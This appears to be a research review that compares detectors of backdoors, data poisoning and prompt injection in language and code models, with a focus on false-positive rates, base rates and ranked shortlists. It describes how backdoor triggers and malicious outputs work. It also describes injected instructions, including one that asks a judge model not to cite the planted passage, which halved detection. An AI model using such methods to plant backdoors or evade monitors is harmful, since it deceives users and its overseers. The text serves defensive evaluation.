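*ConfGuard* describes a detector that can return a verdict of "normal", which FreqRank's ranking cannot do. The detector monitors the probability that a language model assigns to each token as it writes. In ordinary text, this probability regularly drops because several continuations are plausible. A backdoored model has been trained on its malicious sentence thousands of times, so it tends to assign a high probability to every token in that sentence. The detector raises an alarm when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%, and otherwise returns "normal".

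The researchers tested five attacks on three models and three datasets, and published detection and false-positive rates for all 45 combinations. Every detection rate was at least 93%, but the false-positive rates varied much more, from 0.08% to 27.57%. A reader who saw only the detection rates would miss this variation.

Half of the test inputs contained a trigger, a much higher share than a user is likely to encounter. The following table takes the published rates for three settings and calculates the precision at two base rates:

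| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision, half malicious | Precision, 10 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CQA dataset, syntax attack | 99.33% | 0.08% | 99.9% | 55% |
| Llama, SIQA dataset, average of five attacks | 99.43% | 1.65% | 98% | 6% |
| Qwen, CQA dataset, average of five attacks | 94.06% | 18.58% | 84% | 0.5% |

When half of the items are malicious, all three results look respectable. If only 10 in 10,000 were malicious, the first setting would raise about 18 alarms, the second 175 and the third 1,870. The detection rates differ by only about five percentage points, but the number of alarms differs by a factor of about 100.

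*ConfGuard* also shows how a detection rate can mislead when it is reported without a false-positive rate. One of its comparison methods flags text that is unusually easy or hard for a small language model to predict. On one dataset, this method caught 100% of the attacks that use rare words as triggers, but it also flagged 98.75% of the harmless inputs, so it barely distinguished between the two.

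Anyone with an estimate of the base rate can work out from ConfGuard's tables how many alarms to expect, which is not possible for FreqRank. The two detectors do not compete directly, because ConfGuard needs the probability of each token, while FreqRank's customer sees only text. ConfGuard also looks for long malicious sentences, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, and "benign = 1/0" may well have fewer than ten tokens.

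### The comparison with RAP

Borana and colleagues compared FreqRank with one flagging detector, RAP, which was designed for text classifiers. RAP adds a disturbance to an input and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes, on the theory that the change differs between inputs with a trigger and clean ones. A code model has no small set of classes, so Borana and colleagues instead used a standard score for similarity of meaning to compare the model's outputs with and without the disturbance. RAP marked the input as poisoned if the score was above a threshold.

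By this method, RAP identified 20.3% of the triggered inputs, while FreqRank put the malicious string first in 69.1% of cases. The threshold makes RAP's figure almost meaningless, so the gap between the two rates is not decisive.

To set the threshold, Borana and colleagues measured the similarity score on ten clean samples and took the 75th percentile. About a quarter of clean inputs score above that point, so RAP would flag them. A program that flagged a quarter of inputs at random would also flag about 25% of the triggered ones. RAP did no better than that on seven of the nine models, and on one of them it flagged just 8%.

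Ten samples are also too few to estimate a 75th percentile reliably. If the threshold is the eighth-lowest of ten random scores, the share of clean inputs above it can easily be anywhere from 7% to 56%. Borana and colleagues do not report how many clean inputs RAP flagged, so readers cannot tell where in this range their threshold fell.

Changing the threshold shows why the comparison fails. With its threshold at the 25th percentile, RAP would flag about three quarters of clean inputs. If it cannot tell clean inputs from triggered ones, it would also flag about three quarters of the triggered ones. That rate would exceed FreqRank's 69.1%, although RAP would be no better at detection than before. A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, and two detection rates are comparable only when their false-positive rates are similar.

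RAP probably did poorly because the malicious string was a small part of each output. In a classifier, a trigger can determine the entire answer. Here the trigger added one short line to a function, so the similarity score mostly reflected the ordinary code around that line. This suggests that the adapted method does not suit the attack, but it is weak evidence about how RAP performs on the classifiers it was meant for.

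The two detectors also had different tasks. RAP classifies a whole input as suspicious or not, while FreqRank picks out a string without assessing whether the input is suspicious. FreqRank's task was harder in that it had to identify the exact text, but easier in that every input in the test was triggered, so it was not penalized for treating them all as suspicious.

The "35-50% more effective" claim is about how often each method ranks the malicious output first. FreqRank does so 36 percentage points more often than sorting by length and 49 points more often than RAP. Its published rate is about twice that of sorting by length and 3.4 times RAP's, so "35-50% more" understates the gap. In the abstract, this claim comes shortly after the 98% top-five rate, so a reader could easily assume that both refer to the same test. The comparison with sorting by length is sound because both methods rank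 the same kind of candidate on the same inputs, but the comparison with RAP shows only that this version of RAP doesn't work on code models.

### Allowing an empty list

A ranking detector is comparable with a flagging detector only if it can return no suggestions. An empty list is the right answer for a clean model, but a failure when there is a malicious output to find.

The simplest way is to list only candidates that score above a cut-off, which leaves the list empty if there are none. The cut-off should come from clean models. Khilar uses the highest score from any clean model in a held-out set, and flags a suspect model if its top token scores higher. This flagged every backdoored model in a test of 50, including some for which the detector had named the wrong token. Detecting a backdoor can therefore be easier than identifying its trigger.

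The cut-off also needed a correction, because two of six clean models exceeded it by 5% to 6%. The only unusual thing about those two was that Khilar had trained them in smaller steps. After an adjustment for the overall size of the weight changes, none of the six exceeded the cut-off. That is encouraging, but with only six models, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 39%.

A cut-off on the number of outputs that contain a string would not be enough for FreqRank, because boilerplate can occur in all ten. A better score would compare that number with how often a trusted model writes the same string when given the same inputs, much as Khilar compares each token with its usual score. "return result" would then score low because both models write it often. This would require a trusted model for the same task, which FreqRank does not currently use.

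With a cut-off, a paper can report two rates for each setting: the share of triggered cases with the malicious string in the top five, and the share of harmless cases with any suggestions at all. The invented figures below show how they might change, and what they would mean for 10,000 outputs of which 10 are malicious:

| Cut-off | Triggered cases with a top-five hit | Harmless cases with a list | Lists to review | Attacks found |
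|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 10,000 | 9.8 |
| Moderate | 95% | 40% | About 4,000 | 9.5 |
| Strict | 80% | 5% | About 500 | 8 |

The strict cut-off lowers the top-five rate by 18 percentage points, so it would look much worse in a paper that reported only that rate. But it is by far the best choice for a reviewer with time to check 500 lists. Without a cut-off, two random samples of 500 lists would together include only about one attack on average.

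Borana and colleagues outline an automatic version of the detector that can also end without flagging any string. It treats the first string on the list as malicious, looks for a matching trigger, and tests that trigger on new inputs. If the string does not reappear, it tries the second and then the third, and if both fail, it classifies the model as not poisoned. Because it stops after three strings, it can find the malicious one at most 93% of the time, which is FreqRank's top-three rate. In the remaining cases, it would classify a backdoored model as clean unless another input exposed the backdoor.

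This version could also raise false alarms, though the paper doesn't test it on clean models. Suppose the first string is "return result" and the supposed trigger is the opening of a function that divides two numbers. Inserting that opening into new inputs could well make a clean model write "return result" again, which would count as confirmation under this check.

Such a test would take relatively little time, because Borana and colleagues already have a clean counterpart for each of their nine backdoored models. Running 100 inputs on each counterpart, with ten mutants per input, would require 9,000 responses. At the speeds they report, that would take about 38 hours, compared with up to 255 hours for all their other experiments.

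The harmless inputs should include difficult ones. Language models are more confident about text they have seen before, which could mislead ConfGuard, so its developers also ran it on 2,000 harmless examples from the training data. The average false-positive rate stayed below 9% for every dataset and malicious sentence, but it reached 32% for one combination under one attack. For FreqRank, the equivalent would be requests that produce a lot of boilerplate. The test should also cover backdoored models run without the trigger and models without a backdoor, because a detector can behave differently on the two. In one of Khilar's models, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the detector still ranked its trigger first.

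The rarer malicious outputs are, the more harmless cases the test needs. If a detector raised no false alarms in 100 harmless cases, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%, or about 370 false alarms in 10,000 outputs. With 900 cases, the number in FreqRank's main test, the upper limit falls to 0.4%, which would still allow about 40 false alarms for every 10 malicious outputs.

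## What happens to the suggestions after they are listed

A ranking detector does not stop an attack by itself. When the malicious string is among its first five suggestions, a reviewer or another program still has to pick it out. The share of attacks caught from start to finish is therefore

end-to-end rate = hit@k × (chance of recognising the malicious string once it is listed)

If the detector puts the malicious string in its top five 98% of the time, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the malicious strings listed, they will catch about 88% of them together (0.98 × 0.90). Raising the top-five rate to 100% would add less than two percentage points, while raising the reviewer's recognition rate to 95% would add almost five.

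The chance of recognition may also depend on the malicious string's rank. If a reviewer recognised 95% of malicious strings in first place, and five percentage points fewer with each place further down, FreqRank's end-to-end rate would be 91%. A detector with the same top-five rate but every hit in fifth place would have an end-to-end rate of 74%.

The reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and judge a harmless string to be malicious. If this happens with one harmless string in twenty, a list with four harmless strings has a 19% chance of leading to at least one false accusation. The chance is 23% for a clean model, where all five strings on the list are harmless.

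### How many suggestions to read

The right k depends on how many suggestions someone will check, and a reviewer who is free to choose it should consider how many outputs are waiting. The table applies FreqRank's results to 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are malicious, and shows what each further suggestion adds if the reviewer reads it for every output:

| Suggestion | Attacks it adds | Strings read for each added attack |
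|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | About 1,450 |
| Second | 1.8 | About 5,700 |
| Third | 0.66 | About 15,000 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 30,000 |
| Fifth | 0.17 | 60,000 |

With time to read 10,000 strings, the reviewer would find about seven attacks by reading one suggestion from each of all 10,000 outputs, but only two by reading five suggestions from each of 2,000 outputs. Reading one is better here because most of the outputs are harmless, but it requires more computing. Even the fastest model tested would take about two weeks to produce 10,000 lists one at a time.

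When a single output is already under suspicion, reading four more short strings is worth the few seconds it takes, because it raises the chance of seeing the malicious one from 69% to 98%.

### What programmers do with a ranked list

Papers on fault localization often justify a top-five rate with the claim that 73.58% of developers inspect only the first five suggestions. The figure comes from a survey of 386 practitioners by Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016), *Practitioners' Expectations on Automated Fault Localization*. It asked what they would expect from a tool that locates bugs, including how many suggestions they would be willing to inspect. The survey didn't observe anyone using a list, so the 73.58% reflects only what practitioners said they would accept.

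In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave 34 graduate students two faulty Java programs (a Tetris game and a library for reading XML files) and a tool that ranked the programs' statements by how suspicious they were. Many participants jumped around the list instead of working down it, and they often didn't recognise the fault even when they saw the faulty statement. To test whether rank mattered, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty statement for some participants, from 7th place to 35th in Tetris and from 83rd to 16th in the XML library. Neither change significantly affected the participants' performance.

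This is a reason not to assume that a better rank always helps, but it is weak evidence about the first five places, because all four ranks were lower than that. A later study, *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, was more favourable. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) gave 36 professional developers 16 real bugs from open-source projects, and ranked lists saved them time even when only moderately accurate.

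These studies all concern ordinary bugs, where the programmer knows that something is wrong and can rerun the program to test a theory. A reviewer of FreqRank's list may have no failure to explain, and an attacker may have written the malicious line to look normal. But five short strings are easier to judge than a statement that makes sense only within a whole program. Without a test of reviewers on malicious strings, the 90% in the calculation above is an assumption.

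### Testing each suggestion on the model

Software can test the suggestions by experiment instead of relying on a reviewer's judgement. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* describes an automatic procedure that tests the first three strings in turn. This procedure can succeed in at most 93% of cases, and Borana and colleagues report no end-to-end results for it. They also do not specify how many new inputs to use when checking whether a candidate trigger brings the string back, or how many outputs must contain the string.

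The next table compares two possible rules, assuming 20 new inputs. The rates in the first two rows come from FreqRank's tests, but the rates for boilerplate are invented.

| What the procedure is testing | Chance that the string appears in an output | At least 1 output in 20 | At least 10 outputs in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious string, correct trigger, weakest of the nine backdoors | 76.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99% |
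| Malicious string, wrong trigger | 4.1% | 57% | Under 0.1% |
| Boilerplate found in 30% of outputs | 30% | 99.9% | 5% |
| Boilerplate found in 60% of outputs | 60% | Over 99.9% | 87% |

If one appearance were enough, the procedure would confirm almost any boilerplate. Requiring ten appearances would reject the less common boilerplate but still confirm the most common.

Running the same 20 inputs without the candidate trigger and comparing the results would help more than a stricter count. The malicious string would appear far more often with the correct trigger than without it, while most boilerplate would appear about equally often in both sets. The comparison would still fail when the candidate trigger is itself a request for that boilerplate.

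False confirmations also reduce the success rate on backdoored models. The procedure stops at the first string it confirms, so a harmless string ranked first can keep it from reaching the malicious string ranked second. If each harmless string had a 20% chance of being confirmed, the procedure would name the malicious string in at most 87% of cases. With a 50% chance, the limit would be 80%. The procedure would still correctly classify a model as poisoned after confirming a harmless string, so a test on backdoored models that checked only the verdict would miss the error.

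To find a candidate trigger, the procedure also needs several different inputs that contain it. The ten mutants of a single input share most of the original prompt, so the text they have in common would include much more than the trigger. A customer with only one suspicious output would first have to find others like it.

### Microsoft's ranked list of triggers

Other tools look for the trigger without first identifying a malicious output. Microsoft announced one in February 2026, a scanner for language models whose weights are openly available. It relies on three properties that the company's researchers observed in backdoored models:

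- **Attention:** a model's attention weights measure how strongly each token influences the processing of others. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output much more predictable.
- **Memorised training data:** when the researchers prompted a backdoored model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, it often reproduced fragments of the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger.
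- **Inexact triggers:** part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often activates the backdoor too. In some models, a single token is enough.

The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then extracts suspicious substrings from it. It scores each substring on how well it fits the three properties and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does or further training of the model.

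A candidate trigger is easier to check than a candidate output, because an auditor can add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A candidate that is only partly right may still activate the backdoor, though this may not hold for every attack. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, backdoors from aggressive training responded only to the exact trigger.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It reports that the scanner is effective and has a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no numbers for either claim. The announcement also doesn't explain how Microsoft decides from the ranked list whether a model is backdoored. Without a cut-off or a confirmation test, an auditor who scanned a clean model could get a list of harmless fragments, as FreqRank's users would.

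The scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same response, which are also the kind FreqRank is designed for. Triggers that lead to varied outputs, such as many different kinds of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Removing every suggestion

When deleting harmless items does little damage, a defender can delete the whole shortlist and may not need to identify the malicious item. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this on attacks that plant text in the material a language model reads before it answers. In a prompt injection, the planted text is an instruction, such as to give a particular wrong answer. In a knowledge corruption attack, it is usually false information in a database that the model consults.

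TracLLM starts from an answer already known to be bad and looks for the K passages (normally 5) that contributed most to it. It splits the passages into groups and scores each group by how much it raises the probability of the bad answer when added to various combinations of the others. It keeps the K highest-scoring groups, halves them and scores the halves, repeating this until each group is a single passage. K determines both the length of the final list and how many groups the method keeps in each round.

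Deleting the passages together matters because attackers often plant several copies of the same instruction. If five passages contain it, removing one hardly changes the answer, since the other four still have their effect. On the MuSiQue dataset, a method that scores passages by removing them one at a time had a precision of 17%, compared with 94% for TracLLM.

The number of planted texts has a large effect on both precision and recall. These results are averages over three datasets for each type of attack, with five passages on every list:

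| Planted texts | Prompt injection: precision | Prompt injection: recall | Knowledge corruption: precision | Knowledge corruption: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 93% | 18% | 92% |
| 3 | 66% | 89% | 53% | 88% |
| 5 | 96% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Precision is low in the first row mostly because a list of five with one malicious item cannot exceed 20%. The prompt injection figure is slightly above this limit because an instruction can run across the boundary between two passages, which makes both of them malicious. Recall is lower in the last row for the same reason, since five instructions occupied about six passages on average and a list of five could not include all the malicious passages.

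To see whether deletion stops the attack, Wang and colleagues planted three texts and measured how often the model gave the attacker's answer before and after they removed TracLLM's five passages:

| Dataset | Attack | Before removal | After removal | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Prompt injection | 77% | 3% | 0% |
| NarrativeQA | Prompt injection | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| QMSum | Prompt injection | 88% | 0% | 0% |
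| NQ | Knowledge corruption | 50% | 7% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | Knowledge corruption | 68% | 19% | 17% |
| MS-MARCO | Knowledge corruption | 39% | 16% | 9% |

The last column is needed to interpret the knowledge corruption results. On HotpotQA, the model gives the attacker's wrong answer 17% of the time even without an attack, so removal undoes nearly all of the attack's effect. On MS-MARCO, about a quarter of the effect remains.

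*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method, which scores passages by how much attention the model gives them while producing the answer. When there are several planted passages, this attention is spread among them, so AttnTrace averages the scores over 30 random samples of the passages. It also uses only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, because the rest add noise. With five planted texts, its precision is between 89% and 99% and its recall between 78% and 96% across the same six datasets. On MuSiQue, it takes 22 seconds per answer, compared with 404 for TracLLM.

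AttnTrace also removes five passages. On MuSiQue, this reduced the success rates of six kinds of prompt injection from 57–86% to 1–3%.

### What it costs to remove harmless text

In the prompt injection tests, about 1.7 of TracLLM's five deleted passages were harmless when three texts were planted, and 3.8 were harmless when one was planted. MuSiQue's documents have about 11,000 words and are divided into 100-word passages, so five passages make up less than 5% of the text. For the databases, the model reads 50 passages per question, so five make up 10% of what it reads.

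Whether this loss matters depends on what the passages contain. The tests measured how often the attacker's answer disappeared, not how often the correct answer returned, so a response of "I don't know" after the removal would count as a success. A fuller test would compare the model's accuracy after the removal with its accuracy on the text before the attack.

Another experiment in *TracLLM* shows how harmful removal can be if the original answer was right. Wang and colleagues hid statements in a long text and asked questions that the model could answer only by finding them. When each text contained a single statement, inserted three times, the model answered 76% of the questions correctly. After the researchers removed the five passages that TracLLM identified, the model answered none correctly. TracLLM had worked as intended by finding the text behind the answer, but if a user wrongly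 reported a good answer as malicious, the same removal would delete the evidence for it.

The size of the list, K, involves a similar compromise, since a larger K lets TracLLM list more of the malicious passages but also more harmless ones. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM will list all the malicious passages if K is at least as large as the number of them, but only under strong assumptions. The bad answer must appear if and only if all of these passages are present, or if and only if at least one is. The scores must also be exact, but in practice TracLLM estimates them.

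A defender usually doesn't know how many texts an attacker has planted, so choosing how many suggestions to remove by their effect on the output is more useful than fixing the number in advance. One way is to remove five passages, check whether the answer changes, and run the method again if it doesn't. With ten planted instructions, this took an average of 2.1 rounds and reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. Precision was 93%, so few of the removed passages were harmless.

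### Giving the shortlist to a second detector

A second detector can also decide which suggestions to act on. One experiment passed AttnTrace's top three passages to existing detectors of injected instructions. One of these detectors, DataSentinel, had not been trained on long texts and flagged every clean document when given the full text. Its false-positive rate fell to 6% when it was given only the three passages.

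Its miss rate had been zero because it flagged everything, but the rate now ranged from 0% to 21%, depending on the attack. These are end-to-end figures for attacks that had succeeded. A miss can mean either that the three passages contained nothing malicious or that they contained malicious text and DataSentinel failed to detect it. For the basic attack, the combined system caught 80%. FreqRank's published results don't include an end-to-end rate of this kind.

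On the same attack, the shortlist reduced the share of attacks missed by another detector, AttentionTracker, from 64% to 21%, and its false-positive rate from 13% to 6%. A shortlist can therefore make a weak detector more useful, though even a 6% false-positive rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones if attacks were rare.

CodeTracer, the detector of poisoned training data in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, uses a much longer list. Given malicious code that a user has reported, it uses a language model to summarise the code's unsafe behaviour. It then retrieves the 500 training examples most similar to the reported code and uses the same model to classify whether each one behaves in the same unsafe way.

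Most tests had only 20 malicious examples, so at most 4% of a 500-example shortlist could be malicious. CodeTracer still missed no more than 3% of the malicious examples in any of its main tests, so the retrieval step must have shortlisted at least 97% of them, and the language model must have flagged at least 97% of those shortlisted. In one test, the language model also flagged 40 harmless examples, so about a third of all flagged examples were malicious. Removing the flagged examples reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less in every test.

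Removing 40 harmless examples out of 80,000 is a small loss. Even deleting the entire shortlist of 500 would remove 0.6% of the clean data, which would probably do little harm to the model. The language model's verdicts matter more if the aim is to find out who planted the malicious examples, because without them 480 of the 500 would implicate innocent programmers.

The researchers report that CodeTracer still works well with shorter lists if the retrieval step ranks the malicious examples highly. A longer list is safer but requires more calls to the language model. To include every malicious example, the list must also be at least as long as the number of them. The largest test of the TrojanPuzzle attack had 2,240, so a single list of 500 would have missed at least 1,740. The paper reports high accuracy as the number of poisoned examples grows, so the researchers presumably used a longer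 list for that test or combined the results from several reports.

A language model acting as judge can also be attacked. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the passages behind a wrong answer, and on the NQ dataset it found 88% of the planted ones. When each planted passage ended with a request not to cite it, GPT-4o found 50%. CodeTracer's developers similarly added misleading comments to the malicious code, and they report that CodeTracer still performed well. They acknowledge that an attacker could also submit a false report to make innocent code look malicious, and they suggest that a person check the reports first.

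### Letting the scores decide the length

A fixed k works poorly when the number of malicious items varies. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Patcher* because a trigger can be one token or many. Their backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The response differs with each request, so a tool like FreqRank has no fixed malicious string to find.

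Patcher works from a single reported failure, consisting of a prompt and the unsafe response. It scores each token in the prompt by how sensitive the probability of that response is to small changes in the token. It then divides the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the whole high-scoring group as the trigger, so the length of the list depends on how many tokens score high.

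Between 81% and 91% of the tokens the detector selected belonged to the trigger. On the SST2 dataset, it found between 91% and 97% of the trigger's tokens. Gao and colleagues insert the selected tokens into harmful requests and train the model to refuse those requests. They also penalise changes to its responses to ordinary prompts, which limits the damage from any harmless words in the list. They therefore argue that missing part of a trigger is worse than including a few harmless words.

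On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 91–99% to 0–5% across four datasets and five attacks. The model's accuracy on its normal tasks fell by one to five percentage points. That loss comes from the repair as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much is due to harmless words.

The grouping step always selects at least one token, even from a prompt without a trigger, so Patcher, like FreqRank, cannot return an empty list. But when Gao and colleagues repaired a model that has no backdoor, its accuracy fell by at most two percentage points on the four datasets, and it still refused nearly all harmful requests. A false alarm from Patcher therefore does fairly little damage, at least on these tasks.
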